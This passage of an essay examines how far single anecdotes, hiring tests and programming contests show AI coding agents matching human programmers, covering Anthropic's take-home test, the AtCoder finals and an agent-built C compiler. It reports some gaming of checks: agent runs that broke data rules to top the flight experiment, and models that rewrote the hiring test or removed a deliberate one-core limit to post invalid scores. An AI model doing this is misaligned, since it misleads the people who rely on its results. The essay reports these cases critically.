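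Picking the best of several runs also favours runs that break the rules. In ten of the 312 runs in the flight experiment, the agent's program broke a rule about which data it could use, for instance by training on the flights meant only for checking its progress. The seven highest scores all came from these ten runs. After the researchers removed them, the best score fell from 0.829 to 0.770. A random sample of 20 of the 312 runs would include a rule-breaking run about half the time, and that run would probably have the highest score.

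### Steps beyond the result

Even with an honest count of attempts, a reader who wants to apply a result elsewhere has to justify several further steps.

The most obvious limit of a single result is that it may not carry over to other tasks. In the flight experiment, the agents tuned their programs on flights from 2005 and 2006. When the researchers tested the same programs on flights from 2007, only a third of the improvement remained, though the task had hardly changed. A hotel booking system and a compiler differ far more than flight records from different years do, so success with one is not much evidence about the other without an additional argument.

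Other users may also get different results. Adamczewski and Bloom suspect that mathematically sophisticated people were behind many of the announced proofs, and their prompts are mostly unpublished. In the simulation experiment in *Position*, the prompt changed the result. The agent used the same quantity as its main measure in none of five runs under one prompt, and in all five under another that supplied the formula and the physical reasoning behind it. The researchers attribute the second result to the agent carrying out an almost complete specification. A user who could not have written that prompt should not expect the same outcome.

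When one model has done something, its successors can usually do it too, but a failure may be out of date within months. Astra settled two conjectures where OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had settled none. Even tests of a model under the same name may not be tests of the same system, because a company can change the software and hardware behind an online model while users are still testing it, as Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out.

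The last inference is from the finished product to what the agent itself contributed. A working program proves only that the model, harness, prompts, existing code and human help can together produce it. That is enough evidence for someone who can reproduce the whole setup, but not for a manager who plans to use the agent without expert help.

### When a single case is enough

Social scientists argued about single cases long before coding agents existed. In 1966 the psychologist Donald Campbell and his co-author Julian Stanley dismissed studies of one case as having "almost no scientific value", but Campbell later became one of the method's strongest supporters. Flyvbjerg (2006) describes this reversal in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, a defence of case studies. His main point is that whether researchers can generalise from a single case depends on the case and how they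 chose it.

Part of his defence is falsification, the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that a single counterexample overturns a universal statement, as one black swan overturns "all swans are white". This applies to coding agents only when someone has made a universal claim. One agent-built browser that displays a web page would disprove "no agent can build a browser that displays a web page", but not "agents rarely build good browsers".

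Flyvbjerg's other argument concerns critical cases, which a researcher chooses because the result supports conclusions about many other cases. He describes a clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents cause brain damage in workers. It studied a workplace that followed every safety regulation rather than a random sample. If the damage appeared even there, it was likely to appear in less careful workplaces. Researchers can look for a "least likely" case, where success would be surprising and therefore informative, or a "most likely" case, where failure would be.

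Neither programmer's anecdote was a strong test of the conclusion people drew from it. An agent is especially likely to succeed at a small prototype of a design that an expert already understands, so Dogan's success is weak evidence about harder work, although a failure would have been informative. Sanfilippo was working on his own data structure, which made him one of the people a model was least likely to beat. A win for Gemini would have been impressive, but we can learn little from its failure.

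This kind of reasoning requires knowing in advance which cases are hard, and Flyvbjerg admits he got this wrong. He chose the Danish city of Aalborg for a study of urban planning because he thought rational planning was unusually strong there. Halfway through, he realised that the local business lobby was also unusually strong, so the city was an extreme case instead of a critical one. The risk of misjudging difficulty is greater with coding agents because, as Fithian's reanalysis showed, the time a task takes people is an inconsistent guide to how hard it is for AI. The claim "if it can write a compiler, it can surely write a booking system" may be true, but it needs evidence about agents, not just the fact that compilers are hard for people.

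Flyvbjerg was also defending thorough studies, with archives, interviews and years of work behind them. A short post about one successful session with an agent doesn't qualify. A recorded run could, since the harness can log every command, and a researcher can then see where the agent got stuck and who helped it. Kapoor and colleagues defend single runs on similar grounds, as early warnings of what agents may soon do widely, but they concede that such runs cannot rank one agent against another. Flyvbjerg likewise concedes that large samples are essential for finding out how common something is.

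### One subject, many trials

Medicine has a respected method for learning from a single patient, the N-of-1 trial. *The N-of-1 Trials and where to use them in Rheumatology* describes a trial in which one patient receives two or more treatments in random order and, where possible, neither patient nor doctor knows which is which. Each treatment is given several times, and the patient serves as their own control. Although the name makes it sound like a defence of the anecdote, the trial produces many results from its one subject.

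This repetition is why N-of-1 trials are well regarded as evidence. *Methodological Considerations in N-of-1 Trials of Traditional Chinese Medicine* notes that in 2011 the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine listed them as "level 1" evidence for decisions about an individual patient. That ranking does not extend to whether the drug works for other people.

The software developer Mike Judge applied a similar design to himself in 2025. Kling quotes his account in *AI and Software Productivity*. Before each task, Judge estimated how long it would take by hand, flipped a coin to decide whether to use AI, and then timed the work. After six weeks the difference was not statistically significant, and he thought he would need another four months of data to learn whether AI was speeding him up or slowing him down. According to jmason.ie's *Where's the Shovelware?* (2025), he was a median of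 21% slower with AI, which he accepted could be chance.

Judge took a good precaution by estimating each task before flipping the coin, which kept him from saving the easy tasks for one method. But he knew which method he was using, and the tools have changed a great deal since. He thought his experiment could rule out a very large gain, such as a doubling of his speed. Six weeks of careful records supported only that modest conclusion, which makes his experiment a useful standard for judging reports of tenfold gains from a single weekend.

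Coding agents suit this design better than patients do in one respect. A drug can linger in the body, so doctors may have to leave a gap between treatments, and *N-of-1 trials* recommends that researchers report how they dealt with this carryover. An agent can start every run from the same files with no memory of the last one, as the agents in the flight experiment did. A programmer can't build the same booking system twice without remembering the first attempt, so a comparison with people has to spread different tasks between the two sides.

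A hotel group with a steady supply of small software repairs could flip a coin to assign each one to an agent or to one of its engineers, and hide the source from the person who reviews the result. After sixty repairs it would have fair evidence about its own repairs, its own engineers and that version of the agent. This design does not work for a project that happens once, such as a new browser, because there is no series of tasks to divide between the agent and the engineers. The nearest substitute is to start the same project several times from the same description and report every outcome, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that it is not feasible for evaluators to repeat experiments of that size hundreds of times.

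## A hiring test: Claude against Anthropic's job applicants

Comparisons of AI agents with people usually include few people, but more than 1,000 job applicants have completed the take-home programming test that Anthropic has used since early 2024. The company also gives the test to new Claude models, and in November 2025 it announced that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored higher than any human candidate. Two months later it published the test with an account by its designer, which shows that the announcement had left important details to a footnote.

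### The task

The applicants want to be performance engineers, who make programs run faster on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Tristan Hume, a lead on Anthropic's performance team, spent two weeks designing the test, according to Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026). Applicants get a slow program for an imaginary chip, which they simulate on their own computers. They rewrite the program to give the same results in fewer clock cycles, the chip's basic time steps. The score is the number of cycles, so lower is better.

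The program moves 256 numbers through a branching tree of 2,047 nodes on eleven levels. Each node holds a random value. At every step, the program combines each number with the value at its current node and scrambles the result. If the result is even, the number goes down the left branch, and otherwise it goes down the right. Each number takes 16 steps, returning to the top after it reaches the bottom.

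None of the 256 numbers affects any other, so a good program handles many at once. The chip has two features for this. One instruction can do the same arithmetic on eight numbers, if the programmer has grouped them, and the chip can carry out different operations in the same cycle. *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026), an account by a member of the public, gives the limits per cycle as twelve ordinary calculations, six calculations on groups of eight, two reads from main memory, two writes and one choice between alternatives. The programmer has to schedule every operation, whereas many processors schedule overlapping operations automatically. No operation can use a result from the same cycle. The starting program in the released version barely uses either feature and takes 147,734 cycles.

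Reading the tree is the main obstacle. Each of the 256 numbers needs 16 node values, which makes 4,096 reads, and at two reads per cycle these take at least 2,048 cycles. The top four levels contain only fifteen nodes, so the program can read those once, keep them in the chip's fast memory and pick the right one for each number by calculation. Every number passes through these levels twice, so this removes half of the reads and lowers the minimum to 1,024 cycles. The extra calculations take up slots in the schedule, and most of the remaining work is balancing them against the reads to keep every part of the chip busy.

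### Three models in one year

Applicants originally had four hours and could use AI tools, since Hume expected a long task to be hard for AI to finish alone. By May 2025, more than half of them would have done better by giving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An unreleased version of Claude Opus 4 that Hume tried next beat almost everything applicants had produced in four hours.

The problem still had unexplored depth, so he used Opus 4 to find where it began to struggle and started a new version there. He also cut the limit to two hours, because four-hour tests were hard to schedule and delayed hiring by weeks. The new version lasted several months.

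Hume watched an early version of Opus 4.5 take the test in Claude Code. The model passed Anthropic's threshold for applicants in under an hour, then stopped because it concluded, as most people do, that it had reached the limit set by memory. When Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found a way around the limit. After two hours it had matched the best human result for that time limit, which came from an applicant who had relied heavily on Claude 4.

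Anthropic published six scores, all from the two-hour version, whose starting program takes 18,532 cycles:

| Cycles | Model | Time | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,164 | Claude Opus 4 | Many hours | Anthropic's internal harness |
| 1,790 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Probably two hours | One casual session in Claude Code |
| 1,579 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Two hours | Internal harness |
| 1,548 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many more than two hours | Internal harness |
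| 1,487 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours | Internal harness |
| 1,363 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours | Improved internal harness |

The best human two-hour result was about 1,790 cycles. Opus 4.5 needed 12% fewer cycles in the internal harness, and running for another nine and a half hours reduced its count by a further 6%. The later run in the improved harness used 8% fewer cycles than that.

### What "any human candidate ever" meant

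The launch claim comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025), which gives the two-hour limit in the same sentence. According to a footnote, the harness selected the result from several parallel attempts. This is best-of-k scoring, whereas each applicant had one attempt. Neither the announcement nor Hume's post gives the number of attempts the model made.

The two-hour limit also favoured Claude. People typically spend half of that time reading and understanding the problem before they improve anything, whereas Claude starts making changes much sooner. This is a real advantage for an employer, but it means the test measures reading speed as much as skill at optimisation.

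"Ever" covers fewer people than it suggests, because the two-hour version had been in use for about half a year at most and many of the 1,000 applicants must have taken the four-hour one. The best applicant in the two-hour group was a strong engineer steering the model's predecessor. That makes the model's win more impressive in one respect, but it doesn't show how the best unassisted applicant would have done.

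Hume's hint is harder to assess. He gave it in the Claude Code session and doesn't say whether the runs in the internal harness also had one. Learning that a better score exists helps someone who is about to give up, because it shows they haven't reached the limit. Everyone who has tried the released test has had a similar hint, because Anthropic published the scores with it.

The footnote also states that without a time limit, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code "matched the best-ever human candidate", a claim VentureBeat repeated at the launch. According to Hume's post, however, the fastest human solution ever submitted was substantially better than anything Claude had achieved, even with far more computing. The two statements agree only if the footnote refers to the best applicant within two hours, though a reader would naturally have taken it to mean the best person outright. In the notes to the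 released code, Anthropic (2026) confirms the human lead but declines to say how large it was.

Some applicants had kept working past the limit because they enjoyed the problem, and the strongest of these untimed entries included complete small compilers. In January 2026, the agent was ahead at two hours but behind people who had unlimited time. An earlier METR study had similarly found that people overtook agents once both had longer.

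### Scores since the release

Anthropic tested its own product, chose the harness and announced the result in an advertisement for that product. Publishing the task partly addresses this, since anybody can now run a model on it and count the cycles. Outsiders still can't check the human results, because the applicants' scores remain private. The company did volunteer that people performed better than the model without a time limit, which was hardly in its commercial interest.

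Anthropic invited anyone who got below 1,487 cycles to send in their code and a résumé. On the first day, every entry below 1,300 was invalid because a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier. As in the flight experiment, the best-looking scores were the first ones to check. In one example Anthropic describes, a model finds that the simulator can support several processor cores, writes a program for many cores and gets no improvement. It then treats the one-core limit as a bug and removes it, though Anthropic had set it deliberately.

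Valid entries soon beat Opus 4.5's best. *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* reports 1,218 cycles on 9 February 2026. *Beating Claude at the Kernel Optimization Challenge* describes a program that takes 1,158 cycles and was only 32nd on the public leaderboard at the time. Language models gave some help in spotting algebraic shortcuts for it. Prithvish Baidya recounts that George Hotz's team adapted tinygrad, a general-purpose software library for AI computing, to the imaginary chip and reached 1,340 cycles, also ahead of Opus 4.5.

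The investment firm Paradigm now hosts the leaderboard and counts 650 players and 11,757 runs. These figures can't serve as a human baseline because entrants may use any AI. Baidya quotes a member of the firm who recommended the challenge as a test of "AI tool proficiency".

Newer models have improved greatly on the January figures. In *CORAL*, Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 in three set-ups, including their own harness, which lets several agents share notes and earlier attempts. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* gives reference scores for other models.

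| Cycles | Model | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2,740 | Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenEvolve, an older search harness, 363 scored programs |
| 1,990 | GLM 5.2, a Chinese model | One run of three hours |
| 1,404 | GLM 5.2 | Repeated work over 48 hours |
| 1,378 | Claude Opus 4.8 | One run of three hours |
| 1,350 | Claude Opus 4.6 | CORAL, one agent, 56 scored programs |
| 1,103 | Claude Opus 4.6 | CORAL, four agents, 596 scored programs |
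| 999 | Claude Fable 5 | One run of four hours |

Opus 4.6's result depended heavily on the harness. Its code took more than twice as many cycles with OpenEvolve as with a single agent in CORAL. Results can also differ considerably within the same harness. *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 2,160 cycles in about half an hour for $3, then hardly improved in two more hours. Paradigm warns that its own figures come from single runs and may not be reproducible.

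Qu and colleagues present their 1,103 as an improvement on a best known score of 1,363, but people had been publishing scores below 1,363 for two months when the paper appeared in April 2026. Fable 5's 999 is more significant. According to the 1,218-cycle write-up, the method described there needs at least 1,092 cycles for the arithmetic alone, so reaching 999 takes fewer operations as well as a tighter schedule. Anthropic withheld the best human score from January, so nobody outside the company can say whether 999 also beats that.

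Newer models may also have had help that Opus 4.5 lacked. Two weeks after the release, *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* outlined how a program could take fewer than 1,000 cycles, and other people soon posted detailed solutions online. Qu and colleagues gave their agents no internet access, but the model could still have seen solutions in training.

### Why the score means less for a model

The test seems to pick out good engineers among human applicants. One early applicant scored far above the rest, and soon after joining he found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from university, with little on paper besides their test results. This evidence is encouraging but incomplete, because Anthropic saw only the work of people it hired and can't know how many good engineers it rejected because of the test.

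A restaurant might find that cooks who chop onions quickly also tend to run a kitchen well, because both skills come with years of practice. A chopping test would then help it choose cooks, but a food processor could pass the test without being able to run a kitchen. Claude can do much more than a food processor, but its score on the hiring test doesn't by itself show that it has the other skills that tend to go with a high score in human applicants.

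Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, make this argument formally. They are mainly concerned with intelligence tests and personality questionnaires, whose designers check on a sample of people that the scores reflect the trait they want to measure. That check doesn't cover test-takers of a different kind. Comparing two groups requires what statisticians call measurement invariance:

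F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score, ξ the underlying ability, g the group and F the distribution of scores. The equation requires that test-takers with the same ability y have the same distribution of scores, regardless of group. If a model can reach the top score with less general engineering ability than a person would need, the condition fails, and the same score indicates different levels of that ability in the model and the person.

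Anthropic's staffing suggests that passing the test doesn't mean Claude can do the whole job. An applicant with Opus 4.5's result would have passed comfortably, yet the company still needed more performance engineers. Hume writes that these engineers now largely do difficult debugging, design systems, check that systems are correct and simplify Claude's code. None of this is easy to score in two hours. In the launch announcement, Anthropic also acknowledged that the test leaves out collaboration, communication and the instincts that people develop over years.

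But the objection is weaker for this test than for a personality questionnaire. The applicants do a small piece of the actual job, and a program that takes fewer cycles is faster whoever wrote it. The result is good evidence about short, self-contained optimisation problems with instant scoring. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* notes that even this test leaves out much of real compiler work, because the program never has to branch, every instruction takes one cycle and there are no caches (small, fast memories that hold recently used data). It concludes that the task is an "OK proxy" for the job, and a better one without the two-hour limit.

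### A test that Claude fails

Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI from the test. He didn't want a ban, partly because it would be hard to enforce and engineers use AI at work. Others proposed requiring applicants to beat Claude by a clear margin. Hume feared applicants would spend the two hours trying to understand what Claude had done, and that their best strategy might be to sit back and watch.

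He based his first replacement on one of the harder optimisations he had done at Anthropic, rearranging a table of data on a chip without making different reads collide. Opus 4.5 found a solution he hadn't thought of, rearranging the whole calculation instead of the data. He changed the problem to rule this out, and the model got stuck, but it solved that version too when he let it think for longer. He blames his choice of problem, since engineers on many platforms have struggled with it and the model had probably learned from their work.

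Hume then looked for something unfamiliar and took inspiration from Zachtronics, whose puzzle games have players write programs for odd, very limited machines. Applicants now solve a series of puzzles with a tiny instruction set, using as few instructions as possible. They get no debugging tools and must decide whether to build some. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume tried on it, and colleagues who knew the puzzles less well than he did could still beat the model. Early scores match the quality of applicants' past work.

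Hume regrets that the new test is less realistic than the old one, which gave applicants a sense of the job. He writes that the new one "works because it simulates novel work". It may still select good engineers, but people's lead over Claude on it doesn't show that they are generally better at unfamiliar problems, because Hume chose the puzzles for being hard for Claude. He had also started the earlier two-hour version where Opus 4 struggled, and a later Opus model beat it within months. He reports puzzle results only for Opus 4.5, and in January he was already wondering how long the puzzles would last.

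## Programming contests: the AtCoder finals of 2025 and 2026 and a student tournament

Outsiders could not check the human scores in Anthropic's hiring test, but in a public programming contest an outside organiser sets the task and anyone can read the results. AtCoder, a Japanese company, holds one of the most prestigious contests, the World Tour Finals, in Tokyo every year. OpenAI entered a system in 2025 and 2026. One person beat it in 2025, but nobody came close to its score in 2026.

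### How a heuristic contest works

The finals have two divisions. In the algorithm division, contestants write programs that compute exact answers to mathematically difficult problems, and each program either passes or fails. In the heuristic division, they get a single optimisation problem whose best answer nobody can compute in a reasonable time, and the program with the best score wins. A heuristic is a method that finds good answers without guaranteeing the best one.

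*ALE-Bench*, which tests AI systems on 40 past AtCoder heuristic problems, includes a task much like the bakery's deliveries. The program receives a long list of pickups and deliveries on a map, chooses a set number of them and plans a route that reaches each pickup before its delivery. The score is the length of the route and doesn't reflect whether a driver could follow it.

Contestants submit a program, and AtCoder runs it on a set of inputs and shows a provisional ranking. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), contestants can resubmit without penalty but must wait at least five minutes each time. After the contest, AtCoder runs everyone's last working program on new inputs to decide the result. These are hidden tests, automatic checks that a program's author cannot see while writing it. They prevent a program from winning just because it happens to suit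 the provisional inputs.

In 2025 AtCoder also gave all contestants identical hardware, according to Creative Collaboration's *Exhausted man defeats AI model in world coding championship* (2025). OpenAI's model presumably ran in a data centre, so this could not equalise the two sides' computing power.

### Second place in 2025

AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) dates the 2025 heuristic final to 16 July and gives its length as 600 minutes. Contestants had to guide robots across a grid, placing barriers to keep the number of moves low. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho and used to work for OpenAI, won with 1,812,272,558,909 points. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives OpenAI's score as 1,654,675,725,406, so Dębiak finished about 9.5% ahead. AtCoder scored the entries relative to one another,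 so the margin doesn't mean that his robots needed 9.5% fewer moves.

OpenAI's model came second. It worked alone for ten hours under the same rules as the human contestants, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. OpenAI, which sponsored the event, didn't reveal which model it was, but heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) describes it as specially adapted.

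The model finished ahead of the ten or eleven other human finalists (reports differ on the number), all among the best in the world. This result matters more than Dębiak's win for comparing agents with ordinary programmers.

A shorter contest might also have had a different winner, since the model led for most of this one, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). On the other hand, Dębiak had hardly slept during three days of competitions, and might have won by more if he had been rested.

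### An ordinary contest in December

On 14 December 2025, ALE-Agent, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI, won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, finishing ahead of 804 human participants in four hours. It was one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests, which attract about 1,000 programmers.

The programs had to run an imaginary apple business. Over 500 steps they chose when to invest in machines that make apples, machines that make those machines, and so on. The organisers expected contestants to search first for a good overall plan and then refine it by simulated annealing. This method makes random changes, keeps the improvements and sometimes accepts a change for the worse, so that it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre plan. ALE-Agent's program did roughly this, but it could also rebuild large parts of the plan at once, and it assigned a value to machines before they started working.

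Sakana AI calls this a novel algorithm that beat the intended solution. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees these contests at AtCoder, agreed that it went beyond what the organisers had expected, but noted that the human runner-up had also used large changes to the plan.

Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be hard for language models because it seemed to need insight from experiments. He didn't find that insight in the agent's logs, and he thought people were still better at that part. He thought the agent won because it combined reasoning with more trial and error than any person could do. Over the four hours, it made 4,773 calls in total to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or about 20 a minute. The run cost about $1,300.

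This was ALE-Agent's first win in a series of contests. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that it came 21st among 1,000 human participants in May 2025. Even after the December win, its rating across all its contests was equivalent to 66th place among active users. The company published that rating along with the win, and it shows that the agent was very good but did not usually finish first. Iwata added that it did especially well in short contests.

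### Both divisions in 2026

The 2026 heuristic final, in July, ran over two days, and the organisers chose a problem designed to help the human contestants. Dębiak said OpenAI's system nevertheless "completely demolished human competitors". Understanding AI gives no scores and says the margin is hard to quantify. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's result, but stressed that this was difficult to predict.

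The algorithm division followed a day later and lasted seven hours. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists five problems, worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. OpenAI's system solved all of them for the maximum of 8,300. The best human, who competes as tour1st, scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). Because the system reached the maximum, its score doesn't show whether it could have solved harder problems.

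Different problems were hard for the system and for the human finalists. The system quickly solved the third problem, which no human finalist solved. It took about three hours and several failed attempts to solve the fourth. The runner-up must also have solved the fourth, since his score is the sum of the points for the first, second and fourth problems. Only the system solved the fifth.

OpenAI has released little about how much computing power its system used. During the livestream of the algorithm division, Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at the company, said the system combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness that increases the computing used during the contest. It had no internet access. He added that OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier. The Decoder gives neither the amount of computing nor its cost, so the cost of the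 win can't be compared with Sakana's $1,300.

A second organisation soon had a similar result in a contest with exact answers, the International Olympiad in Informatics, which is the main programming contest for school pupils. In 2025 an OpenAI system had ranked sixth against the olympiad's 330 human participants. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system based on Nvidia's Nemotron models that took the 2026 olympiad's problems under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the pupils. It scored 535.4 out of 600, against 498.27 for the best human. Its makers had trained the model for contests and adapted the system to this one, so the score is weak evidence of how well the same model would do other work.

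### Programs that students wrote in 2020

In *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?* (2025), Panayiotis Danassis and Naman Goel came to a conclusion far more favourable to human programmers. Vibe coding means describing a program in ordinary language and using whatever code a model writes. They tested it with a contest in which the programs compete directly, each running a delivery company with two vehicles.

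In every match an auctioneer offers 50 parcels, one at a time. Both companies bid a price to deliver each parcel, and the lower bidder gets the job at that price. Each program then plans routes for the parcels it has won, and the company with the larger profit wins the match. A good program has to work out how much a parcel would add to its costs and predict the rival's bid. It may also increase its profit by taking an early parcel at a loss, because later parcels along the same route then become cheap to deliver.

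Students at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, wrote twelve of the programs for a course in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. They wrote them in two to three weeks alongside their other coursework. Members of an EPFL laboratory wrote five simple programs for comparison. Four language models wrote the other 40, each making two attempts with each of five prompting methods. All 57 programs played one another twice, swapping companies after the first match, in each of 12 tournaments on simplified road maps of four countries, for a total of 38,304 matches.

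Students took the first five places in the ranking by total wins. The table gives each group's places. The last column shows how many programs finished above a simple program that estimates the average cost of a parcel and always bids that amount.

| Written by | Programs | Best place | Median place | Above the fixed-bid program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2020 | 12 | 1 | 8.5 | 8 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 10 | 6 | 13.5 | 6 |
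| DeepThink R1 | 10 | 17 | 43 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 21 | 32 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 10 | 22 | 41 | 0 |

The abstract's claim of "clear superiority" for human programs is true of the best students. But GPT-5 was far ahead of the other three models and not very far behind the students as a group. Four of the twelve students also finished below the fixed-bid program.

The researchers had also selected the students, taking the top eight from the course's own tournament and adding four who had done well against the simple programs, so the typical student would probably have placed lower. Selection helped the models too. Many of their programs missed time limits or failed to deliver parcels they had won, so the researchers had to generate substantially more than 40 to get 40 that worked. Nobody repaired the students' programs, and one of them lost 184 matches by crashing.

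The two attempts with the same prompt often ranked very differently. GPT-5's two programs from one author's prompt came 7th and 27th. When GPT-5 criticised its earlier program and then rewrote it, the two rewritten programs came 12th and 47th.

The main limitation is that the models were not working as agents. The researchers ran the programs, passed the error messages back and asked for corrections. In one prompting method they also gave the model its program's scores from playing against itself. But the models could not run thousands of their own experiments, the way ALE-Agent did a month after the paper appeared. Danassis deliberately tested what most people could do with widely available models, and the paper limits its conclusions to this one kind of problem.

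The researchers also asked GPT-5 Pro to improve the winning student's code. The new version came tenth, with about 90 wins per tournament instead of 108. They took this as a sign that the model could not make use of a good solution even when given one. One attempt is weak evidence for that, given how much GPT-5's own programs varied.

Nobody appears to have rerun the tournament with newer models. The nearest later evidence is *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (November 2026), which tested how well coding agents could improve strong existing programs for optimisation problems. One program, derived from the winning entry in a 2018 industrial contest, wasted 5.96% of the material, while the agents' versions wasted between 5.86% and 5.92%. On a factory-scheduling problem, the agents cut the average gap to the reference solutions from 3.0% to between 1.0% and 1.7%.

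The agents made these gains on training data, the examples they used while improving the programs. Such gains can shrink on new cases, as they did in the flight experiment. A schedule also has a fixed score, whereas a bidding program's result depends on how well it predicts an opponent's bids. The results make it hard to argue that AI makes expert code worse, but they don't show who would win the delivery tournament today.

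### A headline that lasted a year

Government Technology asked in a 2025 headline whether humans can prevail against AI in coding competitions, and answered "Yes!" That was correct, since a human had just done so. *Humans are still better at competitive coding than AI* (Devlin, 2025), published in the Guardian, made a broader claim in its headline, though the headline ended with "for now". Dębiak told the Guardian that he was probably the last human who would win the title.

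The headline's broader claim was misleading even at the time, because "humans" meant one man and the model had beaten everyone else in the final. Readers could easily mistake one person's single win over a particular model for evidence of how people and AI compare in general. By July 2026, less than a year later, the result had reversed, so the claim and any plans based on it were out of date.

The 2026 result is unlikely to be reversed in the same way, because the best human contestants will not improve nearly as fast as the models. The 2026 headlines can still mislead readers who take "programmers" to mean people who program for a living.

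### What a contest settles

A contest is a good test of a narrow question because both sides get the same problem and deadline, and a formula fixed in advance decides the winner. OpenAI entered publicly, so it could not hide its 2025 defeat. Public entry removes much of the selection effect behind reports of successful sessions with an agent, but not all of it, since a company can choose which contests to enter. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI's models were not good enough for the algorithm division in 2025, so that year's event compared AI with humans in only one division, where the result was close.

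AtCoder also does part of an engineer's job before the contest starts, by deciding what the program should do and writing the scoring formula. For the bakery, that would mean deciding how much a readable plan is worth. Contestants begin without an existing code base, and nobody has to change the program afterwards. Dębiak describes the algorithm finals as heavy on thinking and relatively easy to implement, whereas much professional programming is the reverse.

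ISUCON, a Japanese contest, does include existing code. Teams have eight hours to speed up a deliberately slow web service. *ISUCON2026 準優勝 参加記* (ichyo, 2026), an account of finishing second in this year's contest, describes starting the day by giving a prepared prompt to Claude Code running Opus 5.5, with instructions to put the score ahead of maintainability because the contest was short.

One copy of the agent wrote a description of what the service did. A second copy designed a replacement from that description without seeing the original code, so that the original's slow design would not influence it. The agents then rewrote the service in Rust, shut down the database and kept all the data in each server's memory, except the images. The score rose from 3,628 to 475,546. ichyo mostly watched and asked occasional questions, but some of those questions led to the next improvement, so the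 agents did not do this alone. An engineer maintaining the service for years might well have rejected the design.

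## Large programs written by agents: a C compiler, a browser and the Bun rewrite

The agents at ISUCON took a web service that already worked and rebuilt it within a day. During 2026, engineers gave agents much larger jobs, including a compiler, a web browser and a rewrite of a popular 535,000-line JavaScript tool. The engineers compared the results with months or years of human work, but none gave the same job to a team of people.

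### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, asked sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler that did not depend on other people's code. It had to be compatible with GCC, a free compiler that people have refined for decades, and able to compile the Linux kernel. Carlini specified some of the design, such as the kind of internal representation the compiler should use, and left the details to the agents.

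Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, and a loop started a fresh session whenever one ended. No agent was in charge, and each claimed a task by putting a small text file in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to choose another.

Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, writes that most of his effort went into the tests and the feedback the agents received. The tests had to be nearly perfect, or the agents would solve the wrong problem. He found good compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs with the new compiler, and designed new tests when he noticed a recurring mistake. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks to block those changes. Because the model cannot tell time and would run tests for hours, he added an option to run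 only 1% or 10% of them.

The agents got stuck when they reached the Linux kernel. Sixteen agents can each take a different failure from the hundreds in a test suite, but compiling the kernel is a single job, so all sixteen hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini's solution was to compile a random selection of the kernel's files, making up most of them, with GCC and only the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files the new compiler had compiled. If it failed, the test program could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again until it had narrowed down where the fault was. Different agents could then fix different bugs. The "Almost" in the title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is accurate because the agents wrote the code, but Carlini got them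 past the obstacle that had stopped all sixteen.

The agents wrote 100,000 lines over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux for three processor families and large programs such as the PostgreSQL database. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

But the compiler could not replace GCC. The agents' assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's versions for his demonstration. One stage of starting Linux on a PC allows at most 32 kilobytes of code. The new compiler's output for that stage was more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC instead. Even with all its optimisations on, it produces less efficient programs than GCC does with all optimisations off.

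Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs frequently broke things that had worked, which would worry anyone who had to maintain the compiler for years. He considered the code reasonable but nowhere near what an expert Rust programmer would write. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created the C compiler Clang, also reviewed it and was generally impressed.

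Carlini had given earlier models the same project. He reported that previous Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and that Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. These earlier failures make his success with Opus 4.6 more informative than a success reported alone. It is still one build, so it supports only the claim that such a result is possible.

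### Cursor's browser

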